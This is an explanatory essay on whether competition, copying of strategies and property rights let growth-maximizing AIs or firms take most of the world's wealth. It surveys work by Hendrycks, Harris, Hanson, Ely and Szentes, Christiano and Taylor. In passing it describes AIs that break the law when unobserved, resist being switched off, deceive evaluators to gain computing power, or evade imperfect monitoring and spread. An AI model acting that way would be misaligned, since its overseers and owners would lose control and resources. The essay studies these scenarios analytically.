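# Strategy-stealing, property rights and selection for growth-maximizing AI

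## How selection, copying and ownership affect shares of wealth

Economists and writers on AI disagree about who will control the world's wealth once AI systems can do nearly all productive work. Some expect competition to leave most of it with AIs and firms that care only about growing. Others think that people with different aims can keep what they have if the law protects their property and they can copy the methods that build wealth. The arguments draw on evolutionary biology and the economics of saving, and much of the dispute depends on simple calculations with growth rates.

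A growth-maximizer is an agent or firm that uses all its resources to gain more resources and wants nothing else from them. Suppose one owner is a growth-maximizer and another also invests, but wants to spend some of the proceeds on other things, such as music or raising children. Each starts with a share of the world's wealth, meaning the fraction of all resources that it controls. The question is how the two shares change over time.

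If the growth-maximizer's holdings grow faster than the other owner's, its share rises, even though neither owner has changed its mind. This is selection, a change in the mix of agents or values because some types grow or survive better than others. A population can also adapt because its members learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a paper that models the evolution of AI systems, contrasts two kinds of population. In a Darwinian population, inherited behavior stays fixed and the better-adapted individuals become more common. In a Lamarckian population, individuals also improve their own behavior and pass the improvements on.

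Strategy-stealing is a kind of learning in which an agent copies a rival's way of gaining resources but keeps its own aims for using them. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a utilitarian who competes with an AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the AI does to gather resources, and needs to act differently only at the end, when using them. Carlsmith's main worry is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A growth-maximizer is similar, but it consumes a resource only when doing so brings in more.

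The two owners compete for flexible influence, meaning resources or power whose use the holder can decide later. Money and computer hardware are flexible in this sense, but a warehouse full of paperclips is not. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated essay, argues that if humanity loses a tenth of its power to a paperclip-maker that promptly turns it all into paperclips, humanity loses only that tenth, because paperclips can't be used to gain more power. The dangerous rival is one that reinvests what it takes, because it can then gain more.

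All of this assumes that owners keep what they earn. Property rights are secure when enforced rules let holdings change hands only by consent or through known and limited taxes. People disagree about whether human owners would keep such rights.

### What selection acts on

"Selection for growth" can refer to selection on an AI's final values (what it wants for its own sake), a firm's behavior, or the values of the firm's owners. People in this field often switch between these meanings in their arguments, but we may learn little about owners from a conclusion about firms.

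Carlsmith distinguishes labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents care about. Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will become hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but that human values might still compete if very capable AIs work on their behalf. That would require aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what its owner or user wants.

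Economists have discussed firms in terms of selection since the middle of the twentieth century. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, who held that markets favor firms that act like profit-maximizers, whether or not their managers could do the calculations, because a firm that happens to choose the profitable course grows. But Blume and Easley also report a contrary result from Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's model of firms under uncertainty. Firms that maximized the expected discounted sum of their dividends failed in finite time with probability one, while firms that followed some other rules had a chance of lasting forever. So the firm that serves its owners best may be unlikely to last, though owners who have saved their dividends may stay rich after it fails.

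Selection can also act on AI systems, a level below the firm. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. That allocation is the AI's "fitness" in the model, and a line can approach 100% of the population without the AIs owning anything. Fitness does not have to rise over time. Harris's simplest counterexample is a single line of descent in which each program designs a slightly less fit successor, forever. Fitness climbs to the highest reachable value only under added assumptions, including that every AI has some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies of itself.

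Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, adds that selection acts on behavior regardless of intent. An AI may act as though it wants to spread because AIs that act that way are the ones that spread. It may have other final values, or hardly any.

Wealth shares belong to owners, so what happens at the lower levels affects those shares only indirectly. A company's AI can pursue growth ruthlessly while the profits go to a retired teacher who spends them on grandchildren. The teacher's share of wealth is at risk if the AI diverts the profits to its own aims, if AIs come to own property themselves and outgrow human owners, or if someone takes the teacher's stock.

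### The share equation

Let a group's holdings grow each year at the rate

*g* = *r* − *c* − *x*

where *r* is the return on its holdings, *c* is what it spends on anything other than growth, and *x* is what it loses to seizure and tax, all as fractions of its holdings. Wages would add a further term. The equation leaves them out on the assumption that AI does nearly all the work and income comes from capital.

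If *s* is the group's share and *ḡ* is the average growth rate of all groups, each weighted by its share, then the share changes at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*g* − *ḡ*)

The reason is simple. A share is the group's holdings divided by everyone's holdings, and a fraction grows at the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. Biologists use the same rule for the frequencies of types in a population, with reproductive success in place of *g*. For any two groups A and B the average cancels out:

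d/d*t* ln(*s*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub>) = *g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>

So only the difference between the two growth rates changes one group's share relative to the other's, whether both grow quickly or slowly.

Suppose humans hold 99 percent of all wealth and a growth-maximizer holds 1 percent. If the growth-maximizer's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, it will equal the humans' wealth after ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years. If it grows ten points faster, this will take about 46 years.

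| Years, with a one-point gap | Years, with a ten-point gap | Human share | Growth-maximizer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 230 | 23 | 91% | 9% |
| 460 | 46 | 50% | 50% |
| 690 | 69 | 9% | 91% |
| 920 | 92 | 1% | 99% |

The decline starts slowly. In the one-point case, humans lose eight percentage points in the first 230 years and 41 in the next 230, with no change in anyone's behavior. The decline continues only while the gap lasts. If a ten-point gap opened for twenty years and then closed, the human share would fall six points to about 93 percent and stay there.

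Copying affects *r*, because if the second owner can invest exactly as the growth-maximizer does, their returns are equal. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (2019) contains a formal counterpart, a model of investors who compete in one market. A single strategy does best at growing an investor's wealth relative to the others', and when every investor uses it, their relative wealth stays constant. Hendrycks lists three conditions for Darwinian selection, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Copying removes the third condition as far as returns are concerned. Two owners who invest identically may still have different goals and keep them over time, but differences in returns no longer make one owner's goals spread faster than the other's.

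Property rights affect *x*. Only the group's net loss counts, since a tax that the state pays back to the same group cancels out. If a rival takes the property, the damage doubles, because the rival gains what the group loses. The size of the loss also matters. If the growth-maximizer in the example seized half of all human holdings at once, humans would be left with 49.5 percent of total wealth, a share that the one-point gap would take 460 years to produce.

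Neither copying nor property law changes *c*. A growth-maximizer's *c* is zero by definition, while anyone who wants wealth for something other than growth will eventually spend some of it. Economists study this difference in terms of saving and patience. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives four conditions under which income inequality would level off after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same rate of interest. The first two conditions concern *x*, the third *c* and the fourth *r*.

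*Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* applies this kind of accounting to real data, splitting changes in the distribution of American wealth since 1962 into savings, returns, labor income, inheritance and several other terms. Higher saving at the top contributed most to the rise in the top 1 percent's share since the 1980s, and higher returns came next. The spending term therefore clearly matters in practice, although the comparison with the two owners is loose because people move in and out of the top 1 percent, and the accounting needs an extra term for them.

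### Shares and absolute wealth

A group's share of wealth can fall while the group gets richer. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two investment funds that start with 50 dollars each. One triples its money every year and the other doubles it. After five years the slower fund has 1,600 dollars, 32 times what it began with, but this is only about 12 percent of the two funds' combined money.

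The same holds in the example of humans and the growth-maximizer. If human holdings grow at 3 percent a year and the growth-maximizer's at 4 percent, human holdings are about a million times their original size by the time the two are equal. With rates of 3 and 13 percent, the two are equal after 46 years, when human holdings are about four times their original size. Someone who cares only about having enough to live well could see no problem with either outcome.

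Shares of wealth can still matter because some resources, such as land and, in the long run, stars, are rival and fixed in supply. One party's use of them excludes another's, and nobody can make more. In Trammell's example, very rich people bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. A person whose wealth has doubled while everyone else's has quadrupled can afford more manufactured goods but less beach. This matters little to most budgets at present, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. Trammell expects that fraction to stay low for a long time and then rise toward 100 percent as solar panels and robot factories fill the planet. If so, shares would matter most at the very end of a long period of growth, when even a small yearly gap in how fast people's wealth grows would have had time to compound.

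Political power is the other reason, and it could matter much sooner. Relative resources affect laws, elections and armies, and Trammell notes that concentrated ownership of capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power. The security of a group's property depends partly on its strength relative to everyone else, so a falling share now may mean a larger *x* in the share equation later.

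### Three views and three disputed points

Hendrycks argues that competition selects for AIs and firms that put their own expansion first, so they will outgrow the rest and the share held by everyone who wants other things will shrink. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that each group can keep its share by copying, because for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an equally effective one. Trammell argues that under secure ownership, wealth still goes to the most patient savers. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) supports this view with a theorem about idealized markets.

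Much of the disagreement is about facts that would determine *r*, *c* and *x*. One is whether people with other values can get AI as capable as the leader's soon enough to earn the same returns. Another is whether those values would slow growth, either through spending or because their holders would refuse to use some of the most profitable methods. The last is whether anyone would enforce human property rights against AIs strong enough to ignore them.

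## The view that competition selects for growth-maximizers

Competition can spread a way of life that few people would choose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives farming as the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone deciding that nearly everyone should farm.

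People who expect growth-maximizers to win think AI could start another change like this. Writers have made the argument about AIs, space colonists and firms. They often show that competition favors something, but not always growth-maximizers, and the winners don't always end up with the wealth.

### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for Darwinian selection. AIs will vary because armies, advertising agencies and households will adapt them to different purposes. New versions will resemble old ones because developers reuse the code, data and designs that worked. Some versions will spread faster because customers prefer them and rival companies imitate them.

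The next step in the argument is that competition favors AIs with "selfish" traits, by which Hendrycks means only traits that help an AI spread at the expense of others. Suppose two companies use AIs to run their sales. One tells its AI never to break the law, and the other tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones. The two usually behave alike, but when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, the second AI earns more, so its company grows faster and other companies copy its instructions. An AI that is hard to switch off also has an advantage, since its users are more likely to keep it. AIs could pass through many generations in one human lifetime, so selection might change them quickly.

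Natural selection sometimes produces generosity. Vampire bats, for example, feed group members that failed to find blood that night. Hendrycks doubts that similar processes would protect people from AIs. Returning favors is worthwhile only while the other side has something to give, and people would have little to give AIs far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives. A gene for helping can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. AIs would have much more in common with each other than with people, so this process would lead them to favor each other.

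The point about extra options is right when nobody can tell what kind of AI they are dealing with. It is less clear when they can, because customers may prefer an AI they know will obey the law. The argument also includes no estimate of how much faster the unscrupulous AI's company would grow. Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs with readable rules, like the chess computer Deep Blue, to deep learning systems that even their makers do not fully understand. This move shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept AIs with aims of their own, which customers would have reason to avoid.

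### A model of self-designing AIs

Harris's model is a more exact account of what selection would favor, though it covers only part of the process. In the model, a program's fitness is the computing power that people give its descendants. The chance that a program designs a particular successor depends only on the program itself. The successor can differ completely from it, whereas most mutations in biology are small.

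A line of descent grows in each generation by a factor equal to the average fitness of its current members. If *f̄*(*t*) is that average in generation *t*, the line's long-run growth factor per generation is

*g* = lim<sub>*n*→∞</sub> [*f̄*(0) × *f̄*(1) × … × *f̄*(*n* − 1)]<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Harris calls *g* the lineage exponent. If two lines have different exponents, the one with the lower exponent shrinks toward zero as a share of the population. Suppose one line begins with a program with a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Another begins with a program with a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 1.6. The first line is ahead for eighteen generations. Then the second overtakes it and eventually makes up nearly the whole population. In the long run, selection favors a program more for designing good successors than for its own fitness.

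The proof that fitness rises to its highest reachable value assumes that fitness has a ceiling, *f*\*, and that every program has at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a "locked" copy, which reproduces only itself from then on. For any level slightly below *f*\*, some program eventually exceeds it, and that program's locked copies keep multiplying at the same high rate. Unlocked programs may be just as fit, but they lose at least a fraction *η* of their successors to the locked group in every generation, so they grow more slowly. Locked programs above the chosen level therefore come to dominate the population. Since that level can be arbitrarily close to *f*\*, average fitness must approach *f*\*.

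Traits that earn AIs computing power will spread. Harris considers a case in which people reward AIs partly for being useful and partly for seeming useful, which AIs can fake. If the two rewards add together and AIs inherit usefulness and deceptiveness independently, selection pushes both to their highest reachable levels. Objective tests would remove the reward for fooling people, although AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

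None of this shows that growth-maximizers win. If people gave computing power to the AIs that wrote the best songs, songwriting AIs would become more common. Growth-maximizers would win only if firms and their owners were under pressure to give computing power to the AIs that favor growth, perhaps because companies that back less profitable AIs earn less and can afford fewer of them. Harris also leaves out the merging of code between lines of descent, which could let a line that had fallen behind catch up.

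### Colonists at a frontier

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a setting where nobody allocates resources. In his scenario, our descendants are spreading from Earth a million years from now. Technology has almost stopped improving and is about equally available to everyone. Useful resources lie in "oases", perhaps stars or comets, with nearly empty space between them. Colonists send out "seeds", which can turn an oasis into an industrial base that launches more seeds.

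Copying cannot help anyone here, because everyone already has the same technology. Colonists still differ in what they want. Those who stop to build palaces launch their seeds later and arrive after others have taken the best oases. After many rounds, the colonists at the leading edge all use close to the fastest possible strategy and spend very little on luxuries. They also take large risks. Hanson expects an oasis to send out many seeds, of which only one, on average, survives to settle somewhere new, as with wild plants. In the share equation, returns are equal and selection acts on spending, *c*. Carlsmith's worry about locust-like values concerns the same kind of race.

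A government could prevent the race by making everyone expand slowly, but it would have to act early. While the economy and technology around Earth are still advancing, the government can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once those advances slow, nobody can catch colonists who left at high speed with equally good technology, so threats and rewards from the center stop working.

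But the frontier is only the edge of the settled region, and growth-maximizers need not own the rest. Hanson assumes that the losses from conquering a developed oasis exceed the gains, so whoever develops one first can keep it. Frontier colonists could leave a few settlers behind without slowing down much, and the settlers could use the oasis for whatever they liked. Each type's share of the region then depends on its share of the frontier times how often it leaves settlers. Suppose pure racers make up 90 percent of the frontier and leave settlers at 1 percent of oases, while another type makes up 10 percent and leaves settlers at 20 percent. Once the settlers have filled the empty oases around them, the second type holds about 69 percent of the region. This majority could not last forever, because leaving settlers slows the second type slightly, so its share of the frontier would gradually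 fall.

The argument therefore supports the claim that the frontier selects for growth much more strongly than the claim that growth-maximizers end up with most resources. It also assumes that large settled regions gain no productivity from their size. On Earth, such regions have become more productive because of their size, which helped people far behind old frontiers stay competitive. Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that the assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

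### Firms that fail and owners who stay rich

Alchian and Friedman similarly argued that markets favor firms that maximize profit. Later economists described how this might work. A profitable firm has more earnings to reinvest, so it grows faster. Investors also prefer profitable firms, so less profitable ones run short of capital.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested this idea with a model in which dividend-maximizing firms are certain to fail eventually. An entrepreneur raises money for a risky business by offering investors a dividend policy, and many of the policies that attract investors might also let the firm last forever. If new firms behave in varied enough ways, nearly all the firms that survive after a long time will not be profit-maximizers, even if new profit-maximizers keep entering the market.

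A simpler example shows how this can happen. A firm starts with 5 million dollars in cash. Each year it gains 1 million with probability 0.6 or loses 1 million with probability 0.4, and it closes when the cash runs out. If its owners never take money out, the chance that it ever closes is (0.4/0.6)<sup>5</sup>, or about 13 percent. If the owners instead want money soon and take out everything above 5 million, the firm is certain to close eventually, because the reserve can't grow and five losing years in a row will always use it up. On average, the firm then lasts 74 years.

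But by then it has paid its owners about 20 million dollars on average, four times the cash it began with. The owners can invest this money in other firms. The share equation doesn't count a dividend as spending, because it only moves wealth from a firm to its owner. The owner's share falls if the owner spends the dividend or earns less on it than other people earn on their wealth. Every firm in an economy could eventually fail without its owners losing share, as long as they reinvested what they received and earned the average return overall, counting the money lost in failures. Whether they would fall behind more patient owners is a separate question.

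In this example, the firms most likely to last are those that keep their earnings. They act more like growth-maximizers than firms that pay dividends do, so selection among firms could favor something like growth-maximizers even if ordinary people owned every firm. This would become a problem for the owners if the AIs running a company could refuse to pay them. It would also matter if the law let an AI-run company exist without outside owners, because its retained earnings would then be its own wealth, and its long survival would raise its share of wealth.

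Other models of firms give different results. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that markets select for profit-maximizing firms, although the long-run outcome differs from what standard models predict. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that "spiteful" firms can outlast profit-maximizers when firms have market power. For example, a large firm might start a price war that costs it $1 million and its rival $3 million. This lowers the firm's chance of survival, but lowers its rival's chance more. An agent that wanted the largest share, rather than the most wealth, might do the same.

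### Breeding and wild selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. To predict which traits will spread, we also need to know who controls reproduction, and at present companies decide which AIs to develop, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would become dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. They also accept that domesticated AIs may be unsafe, since an army could breed AIs to kill, much as some people have bred vicious dogs.

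Hendrycks would reply that the breeders are competing with each other and are under too much pressure to be selective. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Competition can also punish carelessness. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an airplane and can go wrong in many more ways.

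This argument is a good answer to the claim that AIs will become selfish, but a weaker answer to the claim that growth-maximizing owners will gain share. An owner who cares only about growth will select AIs that serve growth, and those AIs can be obedient. Well-behaved AIs could therefore help such owners outgrow everyone else. Customer demand may not prevent this. Airlines became safer because passengers would pay for safety, but few passengers choose an airline based on what its shareholders do with the profits.

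### When the market cannot see inside the machines

Breeders also need to see what they are selecting. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes 2024) models a market in which this may not be possible. Each firm runs one machine on electricity. The machine makes consumer goods and new machines, and it installs its own software in every machine it makes. The software sets *h*, the number of new machines a machine makes before it switches to consumer goods. Production uses up the old machine, so the efficient value is *h* = 1, just enough to replace it. A copying error could then create a few rogue machines with a slightly higher *h*.

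If buyers can read a machine's software, prices can keep rogue machines from spreading. Ely and Szentes describe an equilibrium in which rogues sell for nothing, so a firm that has one gains nothing by buying enough electricity to make extra copies. If buyers know nothing about the software, rogues get as much electricity as other machines, make more copies and take over.

One might expect good but imperfect monitoring to work almost as well as perfect monitoring. In the model it does not. Buyers see how many machines a firm made, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. A normal machine never produces a reading above 1 + *a*, so a higher reading exposes a rogue. Suppose buyers destroy all the copies whenever this happens, which is the worst case for the rogues. A rogue with enough electricity to make all *h* copies then multiplies in each round by

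*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. At *h* = 1 this equals 1. If *h* rises slightly, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of exposure hardly rises at all, because errors near the maximum are very rare. The growth factor therefore goes above 1, however small *a* is.

Suppose *a* = 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer as their size increases from zero to the limits. A rogue that makes 1 percent too many copies is exposed only 0.5 percent of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5 percent per round. One that makes 5 percent too many is exposed 12.5 percent of the time, so its line dies out.

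Ely and Szentes prove that with any such imperfection, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People still legally own 100 percent of the economy, including every firm and all the electricity. Nobody has stolen anything from them, but the prices of machines and electricity are both zero.

The result depends on extreme errors being rare and on machines installing their own software. If all errors within a narrow range were equally likely, the same calculation would give slightly rogue machines a growth factor below 1. If a company loaded each new machine from a checked master copy, much as software companies already do, rogue machines could not pass anything on. The danger would be greater if AIs designed their own successors, as they do in Harris's model.

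### Keeping values fixed

Even if no growth-maximizers existed at first, they could arise through value drift, a gradual, unchosen change in the values of an agent or its successors. Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Assadi explains how advanced AI might instead allow lock-in, a state in which values stay fixed for a very long time. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AIs need not die, and error correction could preserve the information that encodes their goals. If an AI's goals did drift, people might be able to restore an earlier version of it.

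Lock-in would reduce the supply of new growth-maximizers, but it would not stop existing ones from gaining share. A theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher, which Harris reviews, shows why. If offspring always have the same fitness as their parents, average fitness changes in each generation by

Δ*f̄* = Var(*f*) / *f̄*

where Var(*f*) is the variance of fitness in the population. The variance is positive whenever types differ in fitness, so the average keeps rising. Suppose half of a population has a growth factor of 1.1 and the other half has a growth factor of 1. After one generation the faster half makes up 52.4 percent of the total, and the average growth factor has risen from 1.05 to about 1.052. Selection stops only when the slower type is gone.

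Faithful inheritance therefore makes selection among existing types more reliable. The locked copies in Harris's theorem matter because their faithful inheritance preserves any gain in fitness that the population has already made. Lock-in would protect other values if it came before any growth-maximizer existed, or if agents with those values could grow just as fast. Otherwise, protecting those values would require someone to restrain the growth-maximizers.

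### Ending the competition

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This idea is broader than a future owned by growth-maximizers, but the remedies are much the same. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers might agree to the same bans. If defense became much easier than attack, groups could ignore their competitors without risking conquest.

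Many rich countries keep policies that seem to hurt them in competition, such as strict limits on nuclear power. Assadi suspects that these policies survive because selection has lacked time, rather than because it is weak. On this view, technology changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period are out of date before they can spread everywhere. If technology stopped improving, small advantages would last much longer. The share equation supports this point, since a growth gap has a large effect only if it lasts.

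Agreements sometimes work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. AIs might find agreements easier than people do if they could inspect each other's code or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But cheating can be hard to find in code. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling fakes.

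Assadi combines the three remedies into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If each factor were 0.7, for example, the bound would be about 34 percent. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers and sets aside the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. He aims to show that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one remedy will arrive. The bound holds only if such a future is certain when none of the three remedies arrives, and people who think agents with other values can grow as fast as growth-maximizers would dispute that.

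A defensive advantage could also help groups that do not have it yet. If they expected to be safe one day, they could compete as hard as anyone until then and turn to their own aims afterward. Assadi traces this idea to Shulman and Christiano. It requires people to put off enjoying their wealth, possibly for a very long time, and Assadi is unsure they would be willing to wait.

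## The view that copying lets each group keep its share

People who plan to compete now and enjoy their wealth later have to keep up with growth-maximizers in the meantime. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that they can do so by gaining resources in the same ways. The name comes from a proof about board games, but the argument depends more on a theorem about coalitions.

### The proof in Hex

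In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Exactly one of them has succeeded by the time the board is full, so there are no draws. The game also has no luck or hidden information. In any finite game with these properties, one player must have a winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins whatever the opponent does.

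The mathematician John Nash found a way to show that the first player has a winning strategy. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives the argument. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as though moving second. If the strategy ever required a stone in the cell that holds the ignored one, the first player could put a stone somewhere else and ignore that one instead. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the player with the winning strategy must be the first.

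This works because Hex is symmetrical, so either player can use the other's plan, and because an extra stone never hurts its owner. In chess an extra move can hurt, because players sometimes reach positions where every move makes things worse. Modern Go isn't symmetrical, because the second player usually gets bonus points.

Nash proved that a winning strategy exists without showing what it is. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) shows that finding such a strategy can be very hard for a computer, even in games where this kind of argument proves that one exists. People competing with AIs could face the same difficulty, since an equally good strategy may exist for them but won't help unless someone can find it.

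### Taylor's theorem on coalitions

Competition for wealth usually has more than two sides, and the losers often keep something. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor studied games of this kind in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. There are *n* players, and each chooses an action without seeing what the others choose. Player *i* then receives a share

*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>)

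where the *a*'s are the players' actions and *x* stands for facts about the world that the players may not know. In a unit-sum game no share is negative and the shares always add up to one, so one player's gain is the others' loss. The game is symmetric if players who trade actions also trade shares, and nothing else changes. Who a player is then makes no difference, only what the player does.

Suppose the players are 99 human groups and one AI, all the same size. The AI may choose its action at random, with some probability for each possibility. The humans learn those probabilities, and each group separately draws its own action from them. All 100 players now behave alike, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share, *e*. Because the shares add up to one,

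100*e* = 1

and each player expects 1 percent. Together the humans expect 99 percent.

The humans can do this without understanding the world as well as the AI does. If the AI's plan is good because the AI knows something about *x*, the humans' copies are equally good. The 99 groups also don't need to coordinate with each other or keep a common secret. Taylor thought this mattered because a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

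The proof uses each assumption for a different step. The humans can copy the AI only if they know its strategy. Symmetry ensures that players who behave the same way have equal expected shares, and the unit-sum assumption makes each share 1 percent. Without the unit-sum assumption, all 100 players could end up equally poor, or they could all die.

The result applies to each group's average share. If the winner took everything, the humans would have a 99 percent chance of owning the whole world and a 1 percent chance of owning nothing.

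The general theorem covers groups that don't divide so neatly. For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. In the example, *k* is 100. If humans made up 60 percent of the players and the AI's side 40 percent, the humans could form only one group as large as the AI's, with some people left over. The leftover players can't receive less than nothing, so the AI's side expects at most half, and the humans are sure of only half despite being 60 percent of the players.

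A game with colors shows that no better guarantee is possible. Five players have a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular color gives up their dollar, and those who chose the other color divide the money equally. Two of the players are allies, and they choose different colors. The best the other three can do is to split two and one. Three players then lose their dollars, and the two winners, one of them an ally, end up with $2.50 each. The allies started with two-fifths of the money and now have half. A narrow majority could lose a good deal this way, though a coalition as large as 99 percent would lose little.

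Small groups have no guarantee of keeping their share. Taylor describes a game in which players choose from a list of actions and everyone who picked the most popular one shares the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a randomly chosen action. If there are 1,000 actions, an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the majority expects at least 99.9 percent of the prize. A minority that knows exactly how this method works still gains nothing by copying it, because it has too few people to make its action the most popular.

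Symmetry is a strong assumption outside such games. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on where you are. A mine owner's plan to dig in Chile is no help to a bank in London. The bank would need to copy the mine owner's way of turning a situation into a plan, and Taylor admits that it isn't obvious how to work that out from a rival's behavior.

Copying can also use up an opportunity. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes a hedge fund with a million dollars that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can protect its 90 percent share by splitting into nine funds that all invest as the competitor does. But if the competitor profits by buying a few underpriced stocks, ten funds buying them will push up their prices. In Taylor's model this doesn't change anyone's share, since crowding reduces everyone's returns equally. In a real market, the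 competitor may have bought its stocks before the other funds did, and it would keep the profit from buying early.

### Christiano's argument

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) applies this result to the long-run future. Christiano hopes that if unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest, at least 99 percent of the universe's resources will, on average, go to things that humans want.

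The argument starts from the idea that the far future depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has over the choice between them. Christiano expects that groups who disagree will eventually reach efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If an outcome isn't efficient, there is some change that everybody would accept. The groups' relative influence then determines which efficient outcome they get.

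People today can do little about which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. A civilization that reached the stars sooner would get somewhat more of them, but Christiano thinks this gain is small. Our decisions might change the arrival date by decades, while stars and galaxies change over billions of years. If reachable resources disappeared at a steady rate over a billion years, a delay of fifty years would lose one part in 20 million of them. So apart from causing extinction, people affect the far future mainly by changing who has influence over it.

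Money seems to be the easiest kind of influence to copy. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Customers don't need to know or care what the owner will do with the money. Christiano thinks most other ways of gathering resources are similar.

Copying may be harder in politics. A parliament could have obscure rules that let supporters of one set of values outmaneuver everyone else, and their opponents might have no equivalent move. The opponents would need some way to set up a different parliament, and Christiano isn't sure even that would be enough.

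Humans aim for flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips can choose investments that suit that goal, while humans need investments that will still be useful if they change their minds. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore includes the claim that good plans for almost any distant goal can be turned into good plans for gaining resources that suit many goals.

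A majority can copy a minority's strategies, but a minority often can't copy a majority's. For example, a group with 99 percent of the world's wealth could do business only with those who share its values and still find nearly every supplier and customer it needed, while a group with 1 percent would lose most of its trade. For this reason, Christiano compares groups of similar size, and Taylor's proof divides the majority into groups as big as the minority.

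In the comments on Christiano's essay, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how humans could copy a strategy they couldn't observe or understand. Christiano replied that their AI wouldn't have to watch its rival, because it could use whatever procedure the rival used to find the strategy. Dai suggested that "strategy matching" was a better name. On Christiano's reading, secrecy is less of a problem, but people need AIs that can plan as well as the rival and will do so for them.

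Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be a good default. He thinks it makes sense to act as if it were true and then look for exceptions, of which he lists eleven. He worries most that people may be able to build smart AIs but not aligned ones. Other exceptions include institutions with their own agendas, rivals who are better at coordinating or more reckless, and people's wish to spend money on things other than the long-term future.

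Readers were more doubtful. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28 percent, and only four readers went above 50 percent. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that even readers who found the idea interesting didn't consider it established.

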